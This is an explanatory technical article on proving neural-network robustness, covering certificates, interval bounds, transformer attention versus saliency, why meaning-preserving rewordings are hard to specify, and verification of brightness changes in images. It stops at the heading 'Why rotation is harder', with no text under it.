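# Verifying the robustness of transformer attention to semantic perturbations

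## Certificates, pixel perturbations and the two meanings of attention

In machine learning, robustness verification means trying to prove mathematically that a neural network keeps its answer when its input changes within stated limits. Much of this work concerns image classifiers and changes of a few brightness levels per pixel. The problem is harder today because many models are transformers, networks built around an operation called self-attention, which the earlier proof methods did not cover. It is also harder because the changes people worry about in practice are often semantic, such as a synonym, a rephrased sentence or a photograph taken in dimmer light. These changes preserve the meaning but can greatly alter the numbers the network receives.

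### The certification problem

A classifier computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly labels a photograph x₀ as "cat". Its *margin* against a rival class such as "dog" is the cat score minus the dog score, and while that difference stays positive the prediction cannot flip to "dog". Now fix a set S of inputs around x₀, the *perturbation set*, and look for the smallest margin anywhere in it. With c for the correct class and y for a rival:

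m(y) = minimum over all x in S of ( f_c(x) − f_y(x) )

If m(y) is positive for every rival y, the classifier labels everything in S as a cat. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, states the certification problem in this form. A *certificate* is a proof that the minimum is positive. Usually it is a proven lower bound on m(y) that is above zero, which can be computed without finding the exact minimum.

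The perturbation set and the property to be proved on it make up the *specification*. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) divide it into the admissible inputs, their allowed distance from the original, and the behaviour that counts as a failure. This scheme also covers semantic changes if one either restricts the admissible inputs to meaningful alterations or picks a distance that measures similarity of meaning. People choose the set, though, and a proof can be valid for a set of no practical interest.

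A certificate is much stronger than a failed attack. An attack searches S for an input that the model gets wrong. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that makes an error more likely and pulls it back whenever it leaves S. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an attack failing even though a misclassified input exists. The attack was run on a small network and a handwritten eight, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, the network still classified the worst image found as an "eight". Exhaustive search then found an image in the same set that the network classified as a "two". Every input that an attack tries gives an upper bound on m(y), while a certificate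 gives a lower bound.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true. A verifier may also return "unknown", so one that always did so would be sound but useless. An attack can serve as a verifier if we declare the model robust whenever the attack finds no bad input. This verifier is complete, because an attack cannot find a bad input where none exists, but it is unsound, as the eight that became a two shows.

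Soundness proofs usually assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round. In double precision, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that adds in a different order therefore runs a slightly different network. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these misled every verifier they tested. Work on transformers has the same gap. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove their method sound for real arithmetic but compute most of their results in ordinary floating point.

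### The pixel box

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it is a point with 150,528 coordinates. The usual perturbation set is a *norm ball*, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the ball is a box. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is ordinary straight-line distance, so the ball is round. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets each colour value change independently by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

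That leaves 17 possible values per coordinate (fewer near pure black or white). The number of images in the box has more than 185,000 digits, so no one can check them one by one, but a single inequality describes the whole set: |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every coordinate i. The inequality uses the network's input coordinates, so a verifier can start from it directly. There is also little to dispute, because a change of 8 levels is hard to see and surely leaves the correct label unchanged.

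The box excludes most of the changes that happen to real photographs. Dimming the picture by 20 levels puts it outside the box, though it still clearly shows the cat. Shifting it one pixel to the left may change the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against a Family of Semantic Perturbations* makes this point about colour shifts and lighting adjustments, whose norms are too large for norm-ball verifiers.

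Enlarging the box does not solve the problem. At a radius of 128/255, the box around every image contains the same flat grey image. No classifier could then be robust on both a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, since it would have to give the grey image two labels. Uniform dimming has only one parameter, the amount of dimming. The dimmed versions of a photograph form a path through a space of 150,528 dimensions, and any box that contains this path also contains vastly more images that are not dimmed versions of the photograph. Having so few parameters makes some semantic perturbations easier to verify than pixel noise once they have been defined mathematically. Defining them is often the hard part, particularly for language, where no numerical parameter turns "good" into "decent".

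### Search, relaxation and sampling

There are three main ways to obtain a certificate. *Exact search* translates the network into constraints for a solver, or splits the problem into smaller pieces until it can settle each one. It can be complete, but the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the running time can become impractically long. *Relaxation* replaces each operation that is hard to analyse with simpler bounds that contain all its possible outputs, then uses them to derive a lower bound on the margin. It is sound and much faster, but sometimes fails to certify inputs that are robust. *Random sampling* runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and certifies the resulting smoothed classifier, with a small chance, say 0.1%, that the certificate is false.

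In the comparison by Li and colleagues, exact methods scale to the 32 × 32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, relaxations to a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, and sampling to the full ImageNet. They also cite a theoretical result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would certify. This suggests that better engineering alone will not eliminate the looseness of relaxations.

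The simplest relaxation is interval bound propagation, which bounds each value in the network by an interval. A toy example shows its appeal and its weakness. A linear layer takes the inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3 and computes u = x₁ + x₂ and w = x₁ − x₂. ReLU then replaces negative numbers by zero, and the margin is ReLU(u) − ReLU(w). Gowal and colleagues track each interval's centre μ and half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and bias b changes the centre to Wμ + b and the half-width to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both endpoints gives the new interval.

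If each input can move by up to 0.1, u and w both have a half-width of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Their centres are 0.9 and 0.3, so u lies in [0.7, 1.1] and w in [0.1, 0.5]. ReLU leaves both intervals unchanged because they are positive. The margin is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and this positive lower bound is a certificate.

Now let each input move by up to 0.2. Then u lies in [0.5, 1.3] and w in [−0.1, 0.7], which ReLU clips to [0, 0.7]. The lower bound on the margin falls to 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the verifier has to return "unknown". But the model is robust, because the true minimum is +0.2, at x₂ = 0.1 with x₁ anywhere in its range. The bound is too low because it pairs the smallest u, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the largest w, which needs x₁ = 0.8. Interval arithmetic does not track that both quantities depend on the same x₁, and in a deep network the resulting looseness accumulates from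 layer to layer.

The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which is little enough to use during training. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have tight interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, this lowered the verified error rate from an earlier 78.22% to 67.96%, so they could guarantee a correct answer on only about a third of the 10,000 test images. That was the state of the art in 2018, on small images and with networks that had no self-attention.

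### One attention head

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each *token*. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and the model looks up its learned vector, or *embedding*. For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) use square patches as tokens in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. An image of height H and width W with patches of side P yields N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with patches of side 16 yields 196 patches of 768 colour values each. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also places an extra "class token" at the front of the sequence and computes its prediction from that token's vector after the last layer.

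The linear map poses no problem for a verifier, because the interval formula above carries the pixel box through it. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to verify this kind of model. Text has no pixels, so it placed norm balls around the word embeddings instead. How such a ball relates to actual sentences is a separate question.

The tokens exchange information in *attention heads*, an operation that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of the transformer. Write hᵢ for the vector of token i. A head first computes a query, a key and a value for each token through learned linear maps:

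qᵢ = W_Q hᵢ + b_Q,  kᵢ = W_K hᵢ + b_K,  vᵢ = W_V hᵢ + b_V

The *attention score* between tokens i and j is the scaled product of a query and a key, where d is the length of those vectors:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The softmax function turns the scores of token i into *attention weights*, which are positive and add up to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

The output for token i is then the weighted sum of the values:

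oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. Very large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small for effective training. A layer runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs with another linear map.

A perturbation of the input can change every quantity in these formulas. The score multiplies two uncertain numbers, the softmax divides by a sum of uncertain numbers, and the output multiplies uncertain numbers again. Any token can affect any other. A ReLU acts on only one number at a time, and relaxations that work well for it need new bounds before they can be applied to products and softmax.

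### Attention weights and saliency maps

The literature also uses the word "attention" for a *saliency map*, a picture of how strongly each pixel affects a class score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the derivative of the score with respect to every colour value and keep the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. In a linear model, the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel, and they treat a deep network as approximately linear near the given image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the pixels with large derivatives as those the network is "looking at".

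Attention in the saliency sense does not require a transformer. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) uses the word this way, reporting that the saliency map shifts towards the altered pixels under one kind of attack and becomes diffuse under another. Munakata, Urban and colleagues (2022) also use it this way in *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations*. Their verifier handles plain ReLU networks with no attention heads, although the title suggests transformers.

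The two notions may not agree, since a heavily weighted patch is not necessarily an important one. Bastings and Filippova (2020) give a good reason for doubt in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. An attention weight describes one point in the computation, where the vector at a given position may already contain information from other positions, whereas saliency methods typically follow the whole path from input to output. In experiments that they review, researchers could often find completely different attention weights that gave the same prediction. Most of that debate concerned simple text classifiers with only one attention mechanism, so it does not settle the matter for transformers. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads, which with 197 tokens makes about 5.6 million attention weights for one image, and it is not at all obvious which of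 them should count as the model's attention.

Saliency maps are not a gold standard either. Bastings and Filippova note that the derivative alone measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which can differ from how much the input contributed. For example, if a score equals 5x and x is 0, the derivative is 5 but the contribution is 0.

Verification therefore has to check both *classification robustness*, whether the output survives the perturbation, and *attention robustness*, whether the attention survives it in whichever sense one has chosen. Proving one does not prove the other. Munakata and colleagues show a handwritten eight whose label stays the same as the change in brightness grows, although its saliency map collapses. The reverse can also happen inside a transformer, where the weights aᵢⱼ can stay fixed while the values vⱼ change enough for the weighted sum to produce a different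 predicted class.

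## Why a change that preserves meaning is hard to specify

Whether one wants to prove that a model keeps its label or that it keeps its attention, someone first has to write down the perturbation set. For reworded sentences, the difficulty comes down to a short argument:

1. A certificate covers exactly the inputs in the set that someone wrote down.
2. There is no agreed formula for when two sentences mean the same thing.
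3. Every computable stand-in for sameness of meaning lets in some sentences that mean something else and leaves out some that mean the same.
4. So a certificate over such a stand-in does not prove that the model is robust to changes that preserve meaning.

A certificate proves that the model gives the same label to every sentence in a specified set. If the set leaves out a harmless rewording, the certificate does not cover it, but this does not mislead readers who have checked the set. But if the set includes a sentence that deserves a different label, a certificate proves that the model gets that sentence wrong. For example, if the set around "The film is good" also contains "The film is bad", a model that labels both correctly fails verification.

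Meaning has no agreed formula, and the same edit can be safe for one task and unsafe for another. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, work with questions in which users ask a chatbot whether it is a machine. They treat "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" as similar in meaning. The two are similar for deciding whether the chatbot must disclose what it is, but an honest chatbot would answer yes to the first and no to the second. The team also counts adding "not" to such a question as harmless, since a user who asks whether the chatbot is not a robot is still asking about its identity. They leave negation out of their second dataset, which consists of medical queries, because turning "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee" makes the right label doubtful. In earlier work that they review, replacing "good" with "best" could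 change whether one sentence follows from another, though it would surely leave a positive film review positive.

For a classifier, a change to a sentence needs to preserve only the correct label, not the whole meaning. But this condition is also hard to specify, because a formula that gave the correct label of every sentence would already be a perfect classifier, and the neural network would be unnecessary. In practice, people supply the labels, a few sentences at a time.

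The claim about stand-ins is different because it is a generalisation from experience. I know of no proof that a better stand-in is impossible, so the support for the claim has to come from specific cases.

### Four stand-ins, three hard cases

Three cases make good tests for a definition of a meaning-preserving change. "Touching" can replace "moving" in "a moving film" but not in "a moving van". "The film is good" and "The film is not good" contradict each other, although they differ by only one word. "The film bored me" means much the same as "I nearly fell asleep watching it", but the two sentences share no words.

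*Edit distance* counts the words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sentence into another. Replacing "moving" with "touching" counts as one edit whether the next word is "film" or "van". The negation is also one edit away, while the paraphrase of the bored viewer is six edits away. Allowing six edits to that four-word sentence would allow every English sentence of up to six words, whatever it is about. Counting letters instead of words is reasonable for typing errors, but even then "The film is now good" differs by only one letter from "The film is not good".

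A *synonym list* handles negation better, because replacing words one for one cannot insert a "not", but it handles word senses badly. If it lists "touching" as a synonym for "moving", it also allows that replacement in the example about the van. A list compiled automatically from word embeddings can also include opposites. Embeddings are usually trained on the words that occur nearby, and "good" and "bad" occur in much the same surroundings, so their vectors often lie close together. No list of synonyms for single words can produce the bored viewer's paraphrase.

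A *reference embedding* is a separate model that turns whole sentences into vectors, and two sentences count as similar if their vectors are close. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Casadio and colleagues discarded every rewording whose cosine similarity to its original was 0.6 or less. This filter kept 99.24% of the word-level edits to the robot questions, even though those edits included negations, deleted words and shuffled word order. It kept only 67.00% of the rewordings that a language model had written, though some of the ones it rejected were certainly bad. The number of rewordings that count as preserving meaning also depends on the embedding model: two others would have kept 79.17% and 82.01% of the language model's rewordings.

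A *paraphrase generator*, now a language model instructed to rephrase, works on the whole sentence, so it can preserve the sense of a word and produce a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. But it produces only a sample of the possible paraphrases, and some of those change the meaning. For example, one user said they liked chatting to a human and asked "are you one?" The language model Vicuna rephrased this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, and so dropped the question of whether the chatbot was human.

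Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to compare 290 altered sentences with their originals. Among the robot questions that Vicuna had reworded, one annotator found the original label wrong in 20% of cases and the other in 24%. For medical queries the figures were 4% and 0%, with another 8% and 26% marked "unsure". Simple rules for typing errors and word changes preserved the label more often, in 85% to 98% of cases depending on dataset and annotator. In one pair, "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" became "does that make it a machine or a person". The new question is no longer about the chatbot, and both annotators said the label no longer held, even though they rated the two sentences as very similar in meaning.

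The annotators also often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label. Their intraclass correlation was only 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement. The low value partly reflects an ambiguous task, and such coefficients also tend to be low when most ratings are the same. Even so, the disagreement is a problem for using human judgment in place of the missing formula.

### The word-substitution set

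Most work on certified robustness for text settles for synonym lists, because they lead to a set that one can write down exactly. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, give the standard definition. Let x be a sentence of N words w₁, …, w_N, and let S(w) be the list of allowed synonyms of the word w. In their case the list holds the k words whose vectors lie nearest to that of w, within a fixed distance. The *word-substitution set* of x is then

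S_adv(x) = { (w₁′, …, w_N′) : each wᵢ′ is either wᵢ itself or a word in S(wᵢ) }

and the property to prove is that the classifier gives every sentence in S_adv(x) the same correct label as x.

Each position varies independently, so the size of the set is the product of the number of choices at each position. A word with eight synonyms offers nine choices, including the word itself, so a sentence with six such words has 9⁶ = 531,441 versions. A computer could still run a classifier on all of them. A sentence with twenty such words has about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ versions, and checking them all at a million sentences per second would take about 385,000 years.

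Small faults in the lists also add up when substitutions are combined. Suppose that each of the six lists contains just one word that does not fit the sentence. Then 8 of the 9 choices at each position are fine, and 8⁶ = 262,144 versions contain no such word. The other 269,297, slightly more than half, contain at least one. Many of those would keep their label anyway, since a clumsy word rarely turns praise into criticism. But lists that look acceptable word by word can still produce many sentences that nobody would write.

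Bouri and Saoud object instead that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, which they call unrealistic because attackers can use any synonyms they like. Their own method bounds how fast each output of the model can change with each input coordinate. If Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on the size of that rate of change, and an attacker moves each coordinate j by δⱼ, then output i changes by at most the sum of Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| over all j. This bound doesn't require a synonym list, but to conclude that the label stays the same, one still has to say how large the δⱼ may be. Deciding how far a vector may move is no easier than deciding which words count as synonyms.

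They exclude paraphrases because, they say, paraphrases typically fail to preserve meaning. That seems too harsh, since Casadio's annotators put 70% to 76% of Vicuna's rewordings in the top two levels of a four-point similarity scale. They probably prefer single-word changes for the practical reason that there are lists of substitutes for words but no such lists of paraphrases.

### A box around the synonyms

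To avoid checking 531,441 sentences one at a time, a common approach is to replace each word's list with the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and all its synonyms. This suits neural network verifiers, which work on regions of numbers. Six boxes then replace all the sentences. The step is sound because any property the verifier proves on the boxes holds for every sentence in the word-substitution set. However, each box also contains many vectors other than those of the word and its synonyms.

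A toy embedding with two coordinates illustrates this. Suppose "decent" is at (1, 1), "good" at (2, 3) and "great" at (4, 4). The smallest box around them runs from 1 to 4 in both directions. It contains infinitely many points, and only three of them are words on the list. Almost all the others, such as (2.5, 2.5), don't correspond to any word, but the verifier has to prove the property for them too. Suppose also that "bad" is at (3.5, 1.5), which is inside the box even though "bad" is not a synonym for "good". A classifier that labels "The film is bad" correctly will then fail verification.

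The triangle with the three synonyms as its corners has an area of only 1.5 and leaves "bad" outside. It is the convex hull of the three points, the smallest region without dents that contains them, but convex hulls take far too long to compute in spaces with many dimensions. An ℓ∞ ball centred on "good" extends equally far along every axis. It needs a radius of 2 to reach the other two synonyms, so it has an area of 16 and again contains "bad".

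Casadio and colleagues rotate the coordinate axes towards the directions in which the points vary most before drawing the box, a compromise that requires little computation. In the toy example, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives a box with an area of 3 that still contains all three synonyms but excludes "bad". The differences in volume are much larger in higher dimensions. Doubling the width of a box in each of 30 dimensions, for example, makes its volume about a billion times larger.

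### The embedding gap

The toy example is a small case of what Casadio and colleagues call the *embedding gap*. An embedding turns every sentence into a vector, but most vectors don't come from any sentence, and one cannot run the embedding backwards to list the sentences in a region. Casadio and colleagues also use the term more broadly for any mismatch that the embedding introduces, such as placing two sentences with different meanings close together.

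They set out to measure the gap on the two datasets already mentioned. The first has 3,400 questions that call for the chatbot to disclose what it is, and the second has 989 medical queries in the part they used to build regions. A transformer called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 30 inputs and two layers then classifies it. The verifier checks only this small network, so the proof does not cover the transformer or any of its attention heads.

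The team compared two ways of drawing a region around a sentence. A *geometric* region is a cube centred on the sentence's vector, with the same half-width in every direction. A *semantic* region is the smallest rotated box containing the vectors of the sentence and a few of its rewordings. The team generated the rewordings automatically, using character-level rules, word-level rules such as deleting or repeating a word, or the sentence generator Polyjuice.

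They then measured the share of regions that a verifier could certify, and the share of a large collection of newly generated rewordings that fell inside at least one region. They call the second share *generalisability*. The table gives the results for a network without special training. ERAN is a verifier based on relaxation, and Marabou is a complete one.

| Region | ERAN certifies | Marabou certifies | Rewordings inside |
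|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, cube of half-width 0.005 | 88.67% | not given | 1.95% |
| Robot questions, cube of half-width 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions, box around word-level rewordings | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries, cube of half-width 0.005 | 97.86% | not given | 0.09% |
| Medical queries, cube of half-width 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries, box around Polyjuice rewordings | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

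The certified shares are percentages of 3,400 and 989 regions, and the rewording shares are percentages of 144,500 and 11,209 sentences. On medical queries, the verifier certified almost 98% of the small cubes, but all 989 cubes together contained only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings, so the certified rate alone would be misleading. Casadio and colleagues fairly call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Cubes ten times as wide contain far more rewordings, but the verifier can certify few of those cubes.

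Boxes drawn around actual rewordings ease this trade-off. On the medical queries, the Polyjuice boxes hold about as many rewordings as the wide cubes, but Marabou certifies 61.57% of the boxes and only 37.96% of the cubes. The boxes are on average some 200 times larger in volume, so the shape of the region matters as well as its size. Training the network on the worst points found inside such boxes raised the share Marabou certified to 82.24% for the medical queries and from 11.69% to 45.12% for the robot questions. Adding the rewordings to the training data did not bring comparable gains, and it lowered the rates on the medical queries.

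These figures look better than they are for two reasons. First, the last column counts rewordings inside any box, including boxes that the verifier failed to certify. Nearly nine in ten of the boxes for robot questions had no certificate, so the 47.67% there does not mean that proofs cover nearly half the rewordings. Second, the same kinds of rules produced the rewordings that shaped the boxes and many of those that tested them. Rewordings that people write freely may well fall outside the boxes more often than those from a program that repeats a word.

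The opposite danger is that a certified region contains sentences that do not belong there. The team measures this with the *embedding error*, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the other class. They tested 40,270 altered versions of sentences that were not about the chatbot's identity. In the worst case, 101 of them fell into certified regions, affecting three of the 3,400 regions, an embedding error of 0.09%. One was "You a chump", an altered form of "Are you a chump?" It looks a lot like a mangled "Are you a robot?" The medical regions contained no sentences from the other class.

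This is only partly reassuring. The rate seems to be calculated over all regions, but the verifier had certified only about 22% of them, or roughly 744. Among the certified regions, the rate would be nearer 0.4%, which is still low. The more serious limit is that a search through a finite collection, like a failed attack, cannot prove that a region has no intruders.

### Close in one model, far apart in another

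When a reference embedding is used to measure similarity, sentences that are close in it may still be far apart in the classifier's own embedding. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) works out how large this mismatch can become. It starts from a finding in finance that paraphrases reliably fooled classifiers of market sentiment, even though a strong reference model rated them as close to the original.

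They write e_P for the reference embedding, which they call the *proxy*, and e_M for the embedding inside the *target*, the classifier under attack. An attacker may use any text x′ whose proxy vector lies within a budget η of the original, ‖e_P(x′) − e_P(x)‖ ≤ η, and wants to push the target's vector e_M(x′) as far as possible from e_M(x). Text has no small steps on which to do calculus, so the authors pretend that it does. They describe paraphrases near x by a vector u of continuous coordinates, with u = 0 for the original. For small u, the squared distance travelled is approximately uᵀBu in the proxy and uᵀAu in the target, where the matrices A and B come from the derivatives of the two embeddings. The attacker's problem becomes

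maximise uᵀAu subject to uᵀBu ≤ η²

and the answer is η²λ*, where λ* is the largest value that the ratio uᵀAu / uᵀBu can take. In linear algebra this is the top *generalised eigenvalue* of A and B, hence the title.

Suppose, for example, that one unit of rewording in a first direction moves the proxy by 1 and the target by 2, while one unit in a second direction moves the proxy by only 0.1 and the target by 3. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can take a tenth of a unit in the first direction, which moves the target by 0.2, or a full unit in the second, which moves it by 3. The squared ratios of target movement to proxy movement are 4 and 900, so λ* is 900 and the largest displacement is 0.1 × √900 = 3. The attack works because the target is much more sensitive than the proxy to the second kind of rewording. If the two models were equally sensitive to every rewording, λ* would be 1 and the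 target could never move further than the budget. If some rewording moved the target but not the proxy, λ* would be infinite.

A large displacement flips the prediction only if it is towards the decision boundary. The paper therefore also computes Σ_w, the squared displacement towards the boundary per unit of squared budget. Dividing the distance to the boundary by √Σ_w gives Z_w, the budget at which a flip should become possible. If the target in the example is 2 units from the boundary and the second direction points straight at it, Z_w is 2/30, or about 0.07, so a budget of 0.1 is more than enough.

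The test used FinBERT, a transformer that classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, with a small Sentence-BERT model as the proxy. For each of 185 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly, an existing attack generated up to 40 paraphrases. Z_w was good at identifying vulnerable sentences. When one sentence flipped within the median budget and another did not, Z_w ranked the pair correctly about 91% of the time. It was poor at predicting the exact budget. The linear theory implied that about 97% of the sentences would flip at the largest budget, but the paraphrases flipped about 39%.

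The true share of vulnerable sentences may lie between the two. The attack flipped about 11% of sentences with 4 paraphrases each and about 31% with 25, so a longer search would probably find more. The theory, however, assumes that the target keeps moving in proportion to the step, which is not true for larger steps. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that a failed search certifies robustness only against the paraphrases it tried. The conditions under which their theory rules out a flip are also local approximations, so they are not strict certificates without a bound on the error. And because the proxy determined which paraphrases were admissible, some of the flips could be correct responses by FinBERT to paraphrases that changed the sentiment.

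If a reference embedding defines the perturbation set, the specification depends on another neural network, which has its own blind spots and which nobody has verified either.

### Is language really a special case?

For images, a pixel box is also only a stand-in for "looks the same", but at a small radius its errors are almost all omissions. It leaves out many images that look the same but includes hardly any that a person would label differently, except perhaps around pictures that were borderline to begin with. Whatever the verifier proves is therefore at least a property one wanted. Small regions lack this advantage for text, because the cubes of half-width 0.005 are nearly empty and negating a sentence is one of the shortest edits to it.

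Images also allow a cleaner approach. Dreossi and colleagues describe work in which the search runs over descriptions of a scene, such as the positions of the objects in it, and a renderer turns each description into a picture. The specification fixes the content first, and the pixels follow from it. The nearest equivalent for language is a paraphrase generator, which is less reliable than a renderer because it can change the meaning in a fifth of its outputs.

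I think a crude specification can still be useful, provided that whoever publishes a certificate also states what it leaves out. A word-substitution set does not cover paraphrases, but a proof that no combination of 48 listed synonyms changes a verdict is useful if those are the words that users actually vary. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting every certified rate for text with the share of rewordings inside the regions and the embedding error, and I cannot see a good reason against this.

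The harm a bad specification does also depends on the use. The team has in mind a filter that recognises medical questions so that a chatbot can decline to answer them. If a harmless question falls in a region certified as "medical", the chatbot refuses it and annoys the user. If the filter certified regions as "safe to answer" instead, a question about mixing painkillers and wine could fall in one of them, and the proof would guarantee that the filter lets it through.

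## Verifying changes of brightness, position and viewpoint in images

Unlike rewording a sentence, many everyday changes to a photograph can be described by a formula. For example, brightening a picture adds the same amount to every colour value. This makes the perturbation set easy to write down exactly, but its shape is very different from that of a norm ball.

### A curve inside a ball

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If none of them is above 0.9, adding 0.1 to every value changes the image by an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of √(150,528 × 0.1²), or about 38.8.

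An ℓ2 ball of radius 38.8 around a photograph contains both a brighter version of it and every image made by turning up to 501 of its pixels from white to black. In a photograph of a distant speed-limit sign, changing that many pixels is enough to turn a 30 into an 80. A classifier that reads both signs correctly gives two different labels inside the ball, so no sound verifier can certify it there.

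The ℓ∞ box of radius 0.1 lets every colour value move independently by 25 of 255 levels, more than three times the radius at which Gowal and colleagues left most CIFAR-10 images uncertified. The ℓ2 radii that verifiers reach cover even smaller uniform changes in brightness. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a vision transformer designed for tight bounds and gives certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14. A ball of that size covers a uniform brightening of less than a tenth of a level on a 224 × 224 photograph, and about two thirds of a level on a 32 × 32 image.

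The brightened images themselves, like dimmed ones, form a curve with one parameter. A *parametrised perturbation* is a function g(θ, x) that takes an image x and a short list of parameters θ and returns the changed image. For a range Θ of parameters, a correct class c and a rival y, the property to prove is

minimum over all θ in Θ of ( f_c(g(θ, x)) − f_y(g(θ, x)) ) > 0

for every rival y. Brightness and rotation need one parameter each, and translation needs two. The pixel box is the extreme case, with one parameter for every colour value. The same sets can also serve for proofs about saliency maps.

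With so few parameters, one can test every setting if there are finitely many. An 8-bit image has only 25 brighter versions within 0.1, and shifts by whole pixels are also finite in number. For a continuous parameter such as an angle, testing can't verify robustness over the whole range. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against a Family of Semantic Perturbations* gives the example of a search over a million angles between 0° and 90°, which doesn't check the angles between 30° and 30.00009°.

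### Putting the change in front of the classifier

The same paper introduced Semantify-NN, which turns the problem into one that existing verifiers can handle. It works as follows:

1. Fix the image x, so that the changed image depends only on θ.
2. Write this dependence using operations that a verifier already supports, such as linear maps and ReLUs.
3. Place these operations in front of the classifier as extra layers. The combined network takes θ as its input and returns class scores.
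4. Run an ordinary norm-ball verifier on the combined network, with a ball around θ = 0.

The classifier itself stays as it was, but the verifier now works with one or two inputs instead of 150,528.

For a brightness change θ_b and a contrast change θ_c, each colour value xᵢ first becomes

zᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢθ_c + θ_b

Because the image is fixed, xᵢ is just a constant here, so this is a linear layer whose weights and biases contain the photograph. Values below 0 or above 1 must then be clipped, and two ReLUs do this exactly:

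gᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ) − ReLU(zᵢ − 1)

If zᵢ is 1.3, for instance, the result is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.

In a toy classifier, the margin is the difference between two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, so it equals 0.3. In a box of radius 0.2, where each pixel can change independently, x₁ can fall to 0.4 while x₂ rises to 0.5, which gives a margin of −0.1 and flips the prediction. A brightness change adds the same θ to both pixels, so for any |θ| ≤ 0.2 the margin stays at (0.6 + θ) − (0.3 + θ) = 0.3.

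When brightness changes by up to 0.5, both pixels can be clipped, the first at 1 and the second at 0. A verifier based on linear relaxation replaces each bent curve with a straight line, which bounds the first pixel from below and the second from above. The first pixel is at least 0.55 + 0.9θ and the second is at most 0.4 + 0.8θ. The margin is therefore at least 0.15 + 0.1θ, which has a minimum of 0.10 at θ = −0.5. Because this bound is positive, it certifies every brightness change in the range.

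The calculation works because both bounds depend on the same θ, most of which cancels. The extra layers are not enough on their own, because interval bound propagation does not account for the shared θ and would give −0.1 again, even for changes of up to 0.2.

The table gives the largest changes certified in the Semantify-NN experiments on a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, averaged over 200 test images with a randomly chosen rival class for each. The pixel box here has a separate width for each pixel, which makes it a fairer comparison than a uniform box. Splitting means cutting the range of θ into shorter pieces and certifying each separately. This helps because a straight line fits a short stretch of curve better than a long one.

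| Change | Pixel box | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Smallest change found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (full colour circle = 6) | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

For lightness, the certified range is over 200 times the range certified using the pixel box. It comes within about 7% of the point where an attack succeeds, so a better verifier could extend it only slightly. However, the networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 models labelled only 60% to 70% of test images correctly.

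### Why rotation is harder

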